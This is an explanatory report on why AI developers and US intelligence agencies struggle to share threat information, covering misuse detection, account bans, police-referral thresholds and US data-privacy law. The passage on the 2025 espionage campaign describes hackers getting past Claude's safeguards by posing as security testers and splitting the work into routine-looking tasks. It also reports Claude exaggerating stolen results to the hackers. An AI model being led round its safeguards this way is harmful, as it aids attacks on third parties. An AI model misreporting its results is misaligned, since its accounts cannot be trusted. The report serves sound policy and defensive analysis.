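# Why AI developers and intelligence agencies struggle to share information about threats

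## What developers and intelligence agencies each know

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Intelligence agencies collect secret information about foreign governments, spies, terrorists and weapons programmes. Developers and agencies now watch some of the same people. A state hacker who asks a chatbot to repair code leaves a record with the chatbot's developer, and may already be in an agency's files for different reasons. Producing threat intelligence, which is analysed information about who may cause harm and how, sometimes requires combining both records. Most leading developers are American, so the agencies that matter most to them are American too.

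Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, writes that companies and agencies need information from each other. Companies want government intelligence to help them design safeguards against real adversaries, not only imagined ones. Agencies want quick, regular reports of suspicious behaviour to help them spot patterns and respond. Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, is arguing for a new joint centre and so has a reason to make the gap look wide, but the developers' own publications support much of this description.

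### What a developer can see

A commercial chatbot runs on computers that its developer operates or rents, so the developer can see each prompt (the text or file that the user submits) and the model's output. The developer also has the user's email address or phone number, often their payment card details, and the network address they connected from. Programs called classifiers score conversations for signs of misuse and flag some for closer review.

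AI developers can sometimes see documents that an intelligence agency might have to break into an office network to read. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese, that the company banned for covert propaganda about American data centres and tariffs. The users wrote in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs to hide their location, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. One group asked ChatGPT to write comments in the voice of ordinary Americans. Its members also had ChatGPT polish their internal work reports, one of which explained how to build lifelike Facebook personas and keep backup accounts.

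OpenAI could say less about who these people were. It judged that the first group probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. The second group's vocabulary suggested a link to China's public security system, but OpenAI "could not establish the operators' precise institutional affiliation". It also could not tell why they had chosen an American model over a Chinese one.

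Other activity never reaches the developer. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy privately. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" favours Chinese open-weight models on local machines, so the accounts found on ChatGPT may belong to the less careful operators. Some business customers have contracts under which the developer does not keep their prompts. A developer also learns nothing about what a user does offline, such as making phone calls or working in a laboratory.

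Users also move between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different models at different stages of one operation. An earlier edition (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for use in other models. OpenAI could read the prompts, but any videos were made outside its systems.

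### The main bodies

Some official names changed in autumn 2026, after a September executive order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Older documents and many people still use the earlier names.

- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps to protect the government's most sensitive networks. Its AI Security Center, which NSA (2025) describes as a gateway for outside partners, dates from 2023 and now appears on the agency's website as the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*.
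- The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad and analyses what they report. It also has a new unit that briefs American AI companies on China's progress, according to Stan (2026), in *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs*.
- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates federal crimes and foreign spying inside the United States.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is a civilian agency that helps companies and public bodies defend their networks. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook on how AI companies can voluntarily share information about security incidents.
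- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests AI models with their developers. Its new name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that a White House office now receives informal reports from its officials, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) that it has no permanent leader.
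- The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists its members as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which share safety information with one another under a voluntary agreement.

### What an agency can see

An intelligence agency usually starts from a person or an organisation, while a developer starts from an account. Intercepted messages may show the agency who employs and funds a hacker. A human source may know what a government means to do next year. An agency that has watched a foreign weapons programme for years may know which technical step is holding it up.

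That last kind of knowledge would greatly help a developer decide which questions about virology or nuclear chemistry its model should refuse, since most have honest uses. Hersman cites a benchmark on which frontier models outperformed 94% of expert virologists as early as 2025, but notes that it measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. Judging the danger requires knowing what would-be weapon makers lack, and the best evidence on that is secret. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes one way round the problem. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear stockpile, itself evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks.

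Agencies, in turn, have little view of what happens inside a private company's model. The US government funded and helped develop many earlier technologies of military importance, but private firms developed frontier AI, and critical information about what the models can do is "siloed" within those firms, according to CSET. A June 2026 executive order directed the NSA to develop classified tests of commercial models' hacking abilities and invited developers to submit their strongest models up to 30 days before wider release, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026). These tests can show what a model could do if misused, but they can't identify who later uses it. US law also restricts what the NSA and CIA may collect about people in the United States.

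Ten days after that order, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the decision and said the trigger was a narrow jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. Access returned on 30 June after Anthropic and the government reached an agreement. According to Hersman, the two sides were making up the rules as they went along, without a shared set of facts.

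The dispute over distillation went better. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, in this case without the owner's permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both said early in 2026 that Chinese firms were doing this to their models on a large scale, and the US government made its own accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory naming six firms. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the advisory said the Chinese government was likely aware of what the firms were doing. The advisory also listed which American models each firm had targeted and how the firm had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A developer's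 records could show the requests that reached its own service, but they were unlikely to show what officials in Beijing knew or what the same firm was doing to a competitor.

### What there is to share

The information that might usefully pass between the two sides falls into five kinds.

1. Indicators are specific traces of hostile activity that others can search for, such as an email address, a payment card or a recurring pattern of requests. Both sides hold them.
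2. Actor identities are the people, companies or government units behind the traces. Agencies will often know more here, as OpenAI's trouble in placing its second group of propagandists suggests.
3. Findings about what a model can do usually reach the developer first. They include "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives to someone attempting a harmful task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on CAISSI's draft guidance for measuring it.
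4. Software flaws include weaknesses in the AI models themselves, such as jailbreaks, and weaknesses in ordinary programs that a capable model can help to find. Either side may come across one first.
5. Attempts to steal models or recruit staff concern the developer as a target. The NSA says that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people", in a statement reported by Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. The companies have begun to hire from the intelligence agencies in response, as Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports.

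Existing schemes and proposals differ on what information should be shared. The Frontier Model Forum covers vulnerabilities, "capabilities of concern" and threats, but it defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. On a plain reading, that leaves out a propagandist who pays for an account and uses it as any customer would. Hersman would have companies pass on suspicious patterns of behaviour, high-risk prompts and outputs, findings about capabilities and evidence of foreign targeting, but not identifiable user logs. Leaving out those logs protects privacy, but it can also remove the one detail that lets two organisations see that they are looking at the same person.

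### Three harmless fragments

An invented case shows why that detail matters. A man opens accounts with two AI developers under the same email address. With the first company's model, he writes a program that remotely changes the settings of a common pump controller, which is routine work for an engineer. With the second company's model, he drafts emails asking maintenance contractors in one American town when they will next service the water plant, as a parts salesman might. An intelligence agency has his address on a list of 400 used to correspond with a foreign trading company. The agency suspects the company of buying equipment for a military intelligence service, but most of the addresses belong to ordinary suppliers.

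Any two of these fragments still have an innocent explanation. An engineer who works on pumps would naturally write to contractors, and a supplier to a trading company might well program controllers or ask about service dates. Together, the three fragments describe someone who is in touch with a foreign military buyer, can alter the pumps at a water plant, and wants to know when the technicians will be there. That would justify an investigation, though it doesn't prove a plot.

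OpenAI's account of a group of users working on Korean-language malware lists requests for help with browser extensions, a sample privacy policy for an app and cryptocurrency transactions. Many of these requests could have come from any software developer, but OpenAI notes that they take on a different significance when a threat actor makes them.

Sending more data would not by itself solve the water-plant case. Suppose that in a year 20,000 of the first developer's customers ask about that controller, and 5,000 of the second developer's customers write to water contractors. Neither company has any reason to report those people, and an agency that received all 25,000 names would learn a lot of private information about blameless customers. The agency would intrude far less by giving both developers the single address, but it has 400 addresses and no reason yet to pick out this one. Sending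 the whole list could reveal that the agency reads the trading company's mail. The match also depended on the man using the same email address for each account. Otherwise, the investigators would have needed a shared payment card or some similarity in his habits to connect the accounts.

### What makes shared information useful

If the agency does decide to warn the developers, its message has to be relevant to the recipient's work, timely, specific, releasable to the person who needs it, and usable by that person.

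A general bulletin about foreign interest in water systems may be accurate but give a developer nothing to search for. The address, with a note to look for work on pump controllers, is specific enough to act on. The Frontier Model Forum uses "noise" to mean information that arrives without context, priority or a clear bearing on the recipient's decisions. It also warns that useful information can get lost because nobody is responsible for receiving it.

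An agency that waits until it is sure about the trading company may send the address after the man has closed both accounts. One official quoted by GovCIO Media argues that because attackers now move so much faster, agencies should share as much as possible, even at lower confidence, and let industry build on it. That makes sense when the developer will discreetly search its account records. It is riskier when the developer is likely to ban the customer, who may turn out to be a legitimate pump seller.

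The last two tests are whether the warning can reach the right person and whether that person can use it. The agency may be free to give the address to a senior executive who holds a security clearance, but not to the uncleared investigator who can actually search the accounts. Some intelligence can't be shared even with the executive, because it would expose the people or techniques that produced it. CSET acknowledges this limit while urging agencies to share more. An investigator who does receive the warning also needs details that match the developer's records. If the agency supplies a passport number and the developer stores only emails and payment cards, the search finds nothing. An NSA official told The Washington Times (2024) that the agency wanted to share what it knew about hostile states so that AI companies could "disrupt the activity at scale". The agency learns whether they did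 so only if the companies report back. Companies also rely on governments for feedback. Another speaker quoted by GovCIO Media, describing efforts to build trust with industry in Australia, conceded that companies that give governments information sometimes never hear whether it was useful.

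## How a developer turns suspicious use into a report

An agency can't act on a developer's records until someone at the company notices a suspicious user and decides to pass the information on. Published cases suggest that the process runs roughly as follows. A program flags a conversation and a person reviews it. Investigators look for connected accounts and try to judge what the user intends. The company then bans the accounts and decides whether to tell anyone outside and, if so, whom. Developers sometimes take these steps in a different order, and at any step they can drop a case that involves a real threat.

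### The automated flag

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it more dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute, so the company investigated. It traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models.

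Some leads come from outside the company. Anthropic describes nine influence operations, two of which it found through tips. One tip came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, and led to a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic. The other came from OpenAI, which had noticed banned users returning to its own service, and led to a network posting fake grassroots comments in Kenya. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators together found these accounts.

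Classifiers miss a lot, sometimes by design. Anthropic built its biological classifier to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, so it did little to impede two state-supported projects on new toxins. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian developer of spying software, but the safeguards worked less consistently when he split the work into smaller sessions. A Russian procurement manager who was evading European trade controls mostly asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, which are routine requests in purchasing. The platform behind the chikungunya request sent its traffic through a service whose contract meant that nobody kept the prompts.

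### Why raw flags would swamp an agency

A developer could in theory avoid all the later steps by forwarding every flag to the government. As an invented example, suppose a developer has a billion users, 1,000 of whom work for hostile states. Its detector flags 90% of those 1,000 and only 0.1% of everyone else. Staff then review every flag, keeping 720 of the true ones and 1,000 of the false ones.

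| Stage | Working for hostile states | Everyone else | Share who work for hostile states |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| After the detector | 900 | about 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| After the second review | 720 | 1,000 | about 42% |

The detector wrongly flags only a small share of harmless users, but it checks so many of them that false alarms outnumber correct flags by about 1,100 to one. An agency that received the raw flags would have to investigate a million blameless people to find 900 spies. If each flag took five minutes to read, the work would occupy about 46 full-time staff for a year.

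The second review makes the reports usable, but the reviewers also dismiss 180 hostile users. The detector has already missed 100, so 280 of the original 1,000 never reach the agency. The reviewers also have to reject 999 of every 1,000 false flags. They could hardly do that by rereading the sentence that set off the detector, so they need other evidence, such as the rest of the conversation, the account's history or its links to other accounts.

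Narrowing the search to suspicious institutions is of limited help. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

### Human review and linked accounts

A reviewer depends heavily on what users write about themselves, which can be surprisingly candid. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating service, probably run from Cambodia. Some of its workers gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. Their prompts suggested that the network was dealing with hundreds of victims at once and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI couldn't confirm either figure, because criminals may exaggerate to both their bosses and their victims.

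Investigators can seldom see a whole operation from one account. According to Anthropic, a man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts while producing fabricated political news. Investigators connect such accounts through shared network addresses, reused instructions and the websites where the output appears. In a case traced to a French advertising agency, about 70 news sites that appeared independent shared the same hosting set-up.

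Links of this kind can also mislead. Anthropic found that two groups of Chinese security officials had used the same exit point of a commercial VPN, but other customers of that VPN could have used it too. One account used to produce a grant application on smallpox-related viruses belonged to a reseller who passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, so attributing all of the account's activity to one person would have been wrong for most of it.

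Stolen credentials cause a worse error. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use a model, and the developer bills the customer for that use. A French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties in spring 2026 ran his hacking campaign for a month on stolen keys, and mixed his requests with those of the rightful owners. If Anthropic had sent an agency the names on the accounts, it would have reported his victims.

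### Intent and identity

Reviewers who know what a user did may still not know why. The toxin researchers described medical aims, but the same work could lead to painkillers or to poisons. Anthropic argues that users who openly state malicious aims are usually amateurs, since a capable weapons programme would describe its work as medicine. The researchers may not know the purpose of their work either. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of scientists on biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Anthropic therefore doesn't claim that the scientists in its biological cases meant harm, and it withheld their names and countries from the public.

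Developers are often just as unsure who a user works for. OpenAI found a probable Chinese operation, which it named *Silver Lining Playbook*, in which people claimed to work for a Hong Kong consultancy while seeking information about Americans and the locations of federal buildings. They wrote in the simplified characters typical of mainland China and were mostly active during mainland office hours. This evidence points to China, but it fits a government spy and a private contractor equally well.

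OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) shows how much a developer can learn from outside research. The company began with some AI-written social media posts and followed them to the International Burke Institute, a supposed research body in Israel. Of 36 articles it checked on the institute's website, 34 were copies of other people's work. One article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the word for a traffic light in Russian and several related languages. OpenAI concluded that the ChatGPT accounts very likely came from Russia. But a few real people in Israel also seemed to represent the institute, and OpenAI couldn't work out how they were connected to the accounts.

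Anthropic states how confident it is in many of its judgements. It has high confidence that an operation against the Muslim Brotherhood was linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, but only low confidence that a user who tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. It also warns that technical skill is now weak evidence of who is behind an attack, because AI lets a lone hacker do work that once took a state-funded team. An agency with its own sources might settle some of these questions quickly, but only if the developer passes on its doubts along with its conclusion.

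### The ban

Developers usually ban an account before they publish anything about it. The ban stops the misuse of that account, and a company that knowingly kept serving a weapons designer would be hard to defend. But the user then knows he has been noticed, and the developer can no longer see what he does next. An intelligence agency might have preferred to keep watching the account for longer.

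Determined users also return after a ban. According to Anthropic, the operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities. Other projects no longer needed Claude by the time Anthropic acted. A consultant had used it to design a telephone surveillance system that covered about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system ran on local computers with other models, so the ban ended his design work but left the surveillance in place. Weapons engineers in northern Yemen, who had test-fired a guided rocket, had likewise built simulation tools that worked offline. A ban can do little more in such cases, and any further action depends on who else learns about the projects.

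### Whether to tell anyone, and whom

Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but doesn't explain how it decides what is appropriate. Its descriptions of individual cases give some idea of what it does in practice.

| Case | Whom Anthropic says it told |
|---|---|
| Thefts of company data by suspected members of the ShinyHunters criminal group | Government authorities, industry partners and victims |
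| Iranian tracking of US naval forces | Government authorities |
| Platform behind the chikungunya request | Affected AI developers and government authorities |
| Weapons engineers in Yemen | "Public- and private-sector partners" |
| Fabricated news in Bangladesh | The platforms that carried it, and other partners |
| Chinese air-defence targeting software with a Taiwan scenario | Nobody specified |

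Anthropic says elsewhere that it shared reporting on its weapons cases "as appropriate", so the last row doesn't show that it kept quiet. But it never names the agency it told, so an outsider can't check whether the information went to someone able to use it. OpenAI's June 2026 report on Chinese propaganda and its August report on the Russian campaign both describe bans, but neither mentions any notice to an authority. The company may have given notice privately.

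Even a willing developer may struggle to choose a recipient. One group in the Anthropic report, whose methods and targets match those of Russian state hackers, went after more than 20 organisations in Ukraine, elsewhere in Europe, and in the Middle East, Asia and North Africa. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. The FBI might want to know about the hackers, the Ukrainian government about its stolen email, and the Wi-Fi companies about the intruder in their systems. Each needs different details, and each disclosure raises its own legal questions about user data. Sometimes a government is the wrong recipient. When Anthropic found a network of deceptive dating apps, it reported the app-store listings to Apple and Google, which could remove them.

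### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known case began in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

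The hackers had got past Claude's safeguards by posing as employees of legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked routine. Anthropic eventually noticed them because the activity was sustained. At its peak it ran to thousands of requests, several each second, which is faster than a person can type. Because the individual requests revealed little, the hackers had time to start their campaign before the pattern became visible.

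During the ten-day inquiry, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. It didn't say which authorities, in which countries or on which day. It published its report in November, about two months after it first noticed the activity.

Whether ten days was fast enough depends on when the victims were warned. In the 2026 cases Anthropic described, one group began stealing a software company's data in bulk within hours of first entering its systems. A developer that finished its investigation before warning anyone would usually be too late to prevent the theft. Anthropic seems to have avoided this by giving some warnings while it was still investigating, but without the dates of those warnings, outsiders cannot tell how much time the victims gained.

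Investigators reading the records also could not assume that every theft Claude claimed was real, because Claude often exaggerated its results to the hackers. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The investigators saw only what had passed through Claude, so they would have needed the victims' help to learn what happened inside the victims' networks.

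The published account contains no indicators, so a security team at another company had nothing specific to look for in its own records. Anthropic also states, without setting out its evidence, that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. It may have given the indicators and the evidence to the authorities, but other companies and independent researchers couldn't test the attribution. The September 2026 report includes more of this detail, such as the domains and a network address that the operators used for the dating apps.

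### Tumbler Ridge and the threshold for calling the police

The clearest public evidence of how a developer decides whether to tell a government about suspicious use comes from a case unrelated to spying. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). OpenAI had closed the killer's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

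O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the sequence in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system flagged an account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the matter to law enforcement. They banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, relays Wall Street Journal reporting that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some of them wanted to contact the police.

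OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio that the threshold required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Both conditions exclude some users. Someone who writes about killing without naming a day may pose a credible risk but not an imminent one, and someone who promises to attack tomorrow may be joking. OpenAI had a reason to set the bar high, since many people write violent fiction or describe violent thoughts without intending to hurt anyone, and a visit from armed police could seriously harm a user in distress. But the rule worked best for users who typed out their plans, and a dangerous person doesn't need to do that.

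OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). The company met with provincial officials the day after the attack, in a meeting arranged beforehand. The British Columbia government told 1130 NewsRadio that OpenAI didn't mention the shooter's account there.

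According to the letter, reviewers no longer expect a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under the new criteria. The company promised a direct point of contact with Canadian law enforcement and regular checks on the thresholds in its automated systems. It also promised to get better at spotting banned users who return, because the killer had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the killer's name became public.

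Some of this work began "several months" before the letter, and therefore before the shooting. Either the decisive change came too late, or nobody applied the looser criteria to accounts that OpenAI had already closed. The second possibility matters for any developer that revises its rules, because old cases stay closed unless someone reviews them again.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. The province claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is difficult to prove because it depends on what the police would have done with the call in June 2025. The province's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to hand over the killer's chats (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). She has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies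 accountable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI*). In October, OpenAI challenged an order from the provincial privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*).

New allegations about the chats appeared in November. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a media report alleging that ChatGPT had discussed weapons and violent fantasies with the killer in the months before the attack. If accurate, the allegations strengthen the argument that OpenAI had grounds for concern, but they don't establish how much information the reviewers had when they closed the first account.

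A threshold written for shootings would work badly for espionage. The hackers of 2025 were stealing data, and Anthropic's account describes no imminent physical danger to anyone, so a strict test of imminent bodily harm would have kept the case from the authorities. A developer deciding whether to report a suspected spy has to weigh factors such as the likely link to a foreign state, the sensitivity of the target and the chance that an agency could identify the user from its own files.

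Under any looser rule, a larger share of reports would again be wrong. In the invented example, suppose that reviewers relaxed their standard and recovered half of the 180 hostile users they had dismissed, but also reported 10,000 blameless people instead of 1,000. The agency would receive reports on 90 more real spies, but the share of correct reports would fall from about 42% to under 8%.

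## When a developer may lawfully give user data to the government

If a developer's reviewers conclude that a customer is probably spying for a foreign state, two American laws affect whether the company can tell the government. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what the company may volunteer. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution bans unreasonable searches and limits how far an agency can get a company to search on its behalf.

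### What the Stored Communications Act forbids

The Act covers two kinds of service. An "electronic communication service" lets users send or receive messages, as an email provider does. A "remote computing service" stores or processes data for the public. One company can provide both. Section 2702, the rule on volunteering information, applies only to companies that serve the public, so it doesn't cover a system that an employer runs for its own staff.

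A covered company next has to separate contents, meaning the substance of a message, from records, which are other facts about the customer, such as a name, network address or payment card. The official text, *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2010), forbids a provider to knowingly divulge contents to "any person or entity". The ban on volunteering records applies only to disclosures to government.

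When a company won't or can't volunteer information, the government may be able to compel disclosure. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) describes three levels of legal demand, shown in the last column of this table.

| Information | May the developer volunteer it to another company? | May it volunteer it to an American agency? | What the government needs to compel it |
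|---|---|---|---|
| Contents, such as prompts and uploaded files | Only under an exception | Only under an exception | A warrant |
| Basic subscriber records, such as name and payment card | Yes | Only under an exception | A subpoena |
| Other account records | Yes | Only under an exception | A court order or a warrant |

Under the rules in the second and third columns, OpenAI may give Anthropic a suspected hacker's email address but needs an exception to give it to the FBI. The Act defines a "governmental entity" as an American federal, state or local body, so, read literally, it also lets a developer volunteer the address to a foreign police force.

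The warrant rule for contents also has gaps. In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (2026), former federal prosecutors Pell and Salgado note that under some readings of the Act, the government can get messages without a warrant if they are more than 180 days old or the user has already opened them. Pell and Salgado would replace these exceptions with a single warrant requirement.

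### The exceptions

The emergency exception applies when a provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. OpenAI's old threshold for calling the police was close to this wording. The exception is of little use against hackers who steal a company's files, because nobody is in physical danger. Under the reporting rule in FindLaw's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, Congress receives a yearly count of emergency disclosures to the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, but not of those to the NSA or CIA.

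A provider may also disclose data with consent. A spy won't consent, but the French-speaking hacker described earlier used stolen API keys, and the keys' owners, who were the actual customers, might be able to. A developer could also argue that every user consented by accepting terms that mention sharing data with the authorities, though courts might disagree. The developer could cite a February 2026 ruling by Jed Rakoff, a federal judge, that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's conversations with Claude. According to the law firm O'Melveny, this was partly because Anthropic's privacy policy expressly allowed for disclosure. But a user can lose that privilege without having agreed to let the company send the conversation to the FBI.

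The exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property fits some threats well. A developer could use it to report distillation, an attempt to steal model weights, or fraud with stolen keys. It fits less well when a paying customer uses the model to attack somebody else. The developer could argue that all misuse harms its service, but on that reading the exception would cover nearly any breach of its terms.

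Companies may also give police evidence of a crime if they came across it inadvertently. A developer that runs classifiers to find such evidence would struggle to show that it found the evidence inadvertently. The next section covers the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), which created a separate route for sharing some information about cyber threats.

### Whether the Act covers chatbots

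All of this assumes that a 1986 law covers conversations with chatbots. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) found no reported decision directly on the question, but predicts that courts will hold that the law applies.

Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that federal communications privacy law clearly covers prompts. For more than 20 years, courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though only a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search terms and entries in web forms as the contents of communications. Prompts closely resemble both. Federal investigators seem to agree that the law applies. A Homeland Security agent cited that law when applying for a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may simply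 have copied the citation from a template. The FBI also used a warrant to obtain a suspect's prompts from xAI, the developer of Grok.

The main counter-argument comes from the definition of a remote computing service. In Justia's copy of the 2020 text, the ban protects data that a company holds "solely" to provide storage or processing, if the company has no authority to read the contents for other purposes. AI developers read conversations to look for misuse, and some train new models on what users type.

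A California appeal court applied similar reasoning to social media in *Snap v. Superior Court* (2024), in which a man charged with murdering his brother sought the brother's account data. In the opinion on the California Courts website, the judges held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they could use customers' information for their own business. If courts extended that reasoning to AI developers, the Act would no longer stop developers from volunteering conversations to anyone. The state's supreme court agreed to review the case in September 2024. GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court* lists the case as fully briefed in January 2025 and shows no decision.

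The digital-rights group EFF told that court that users expect privacy even though a provider can access their messages. Pell and Salgado wrote in Lawfare in 2024 that Congress defined the covered services broadly so that the law would still apply as technology changed. The appeal court's reading would also remove protection from most email, because email companies scan messages for spam and malicious software.

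Judges have made several rulings about chat logs without settling this question. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein made OpenAI hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs in a copyright case, reasoning that users had "voluntarily submitted their communications". It also reports that in June a New York judge threw out subpoenas for a litigant's AI prompts because they were preparation for a lawsuit. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* (2026) summarises a 2026 conference where lawyers agreed that the Act probably covers many chatbots, but warned that a court could decide otherwise because the Act's definitions are outdated. A cautious developer will assume that the Act applies, because users could sue if the company wrongly assumed it didn't.

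### When a company searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government and anyone acting for it, so a private developer acting for itself can search its own records without a warrant. If the developer hands over what it found, an agency may usually examine the same material without a warrant too. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1984, in a case where FedEx workers had opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and passed the parcel to federal drug agents.

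Users can challenge a search only if they have a right to privacy in the data. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that bank customers have no such right in the bank's records, because they have already shared the information with the bank. It has since narrowed that principle. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026, six of nine justices held that police conduct a search when they get a person's phone location data from a technology company, even if the data covers only a short period, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). A month earlier, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) had found no federal ruling on whether the same protection covers chatbot histories. A commentary in Best Lawyers argues that the closer precedent is a 2010 appeals court ruling that requires a warrant for email stored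 by a provider.

The leading case on when a company or charity counts as part of the government is *United States v. Ackerman* (Gorsuch, 2016). An automated filter at AOL, an internet provider, matched one of four images attached to Walter Ackerman's email with a picture that AOL staff had already judged to be child pornography. AOL forwarded the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, as federal law required. An analyst there opened it and looked at all four images without a warrant. Gorsuch, then an appeals court judge, found that the center was a government body or at least the government's agent, and that it had searched further than AOL had.

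A company can become a government agent without a contract or an order. Gorsuch's court, the Tenth Circuit, asks whether the government knew of the search and acquiesced in it, and whether the searcher meant to help law enforcement or to serve its own ends. A company can be an agent even if it also has a private motive, just as lawyers act for their clients while also earning a fee. Gorsuch relied on a 1989 Supreme Court case about drug tests on railway workers. Federal rules permitted some of the tests without requiring them, but the government had encouraged them so strongly that the railways were acting on its behalf.

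After Ackerman's victory, the case went back to the trial judge, who found that Ackerman had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the email after AOL closed his account, according to Midpage's *United States v. Ackerman*. The Tenth Circuit (2020) then allowed the evidence because the center had relied on the law in good faith. Other defendants have made the same argument. In *United States v. Tolbert* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, 2021), a man asked the court to exclude all evidence that resulted from the center opening his emails.

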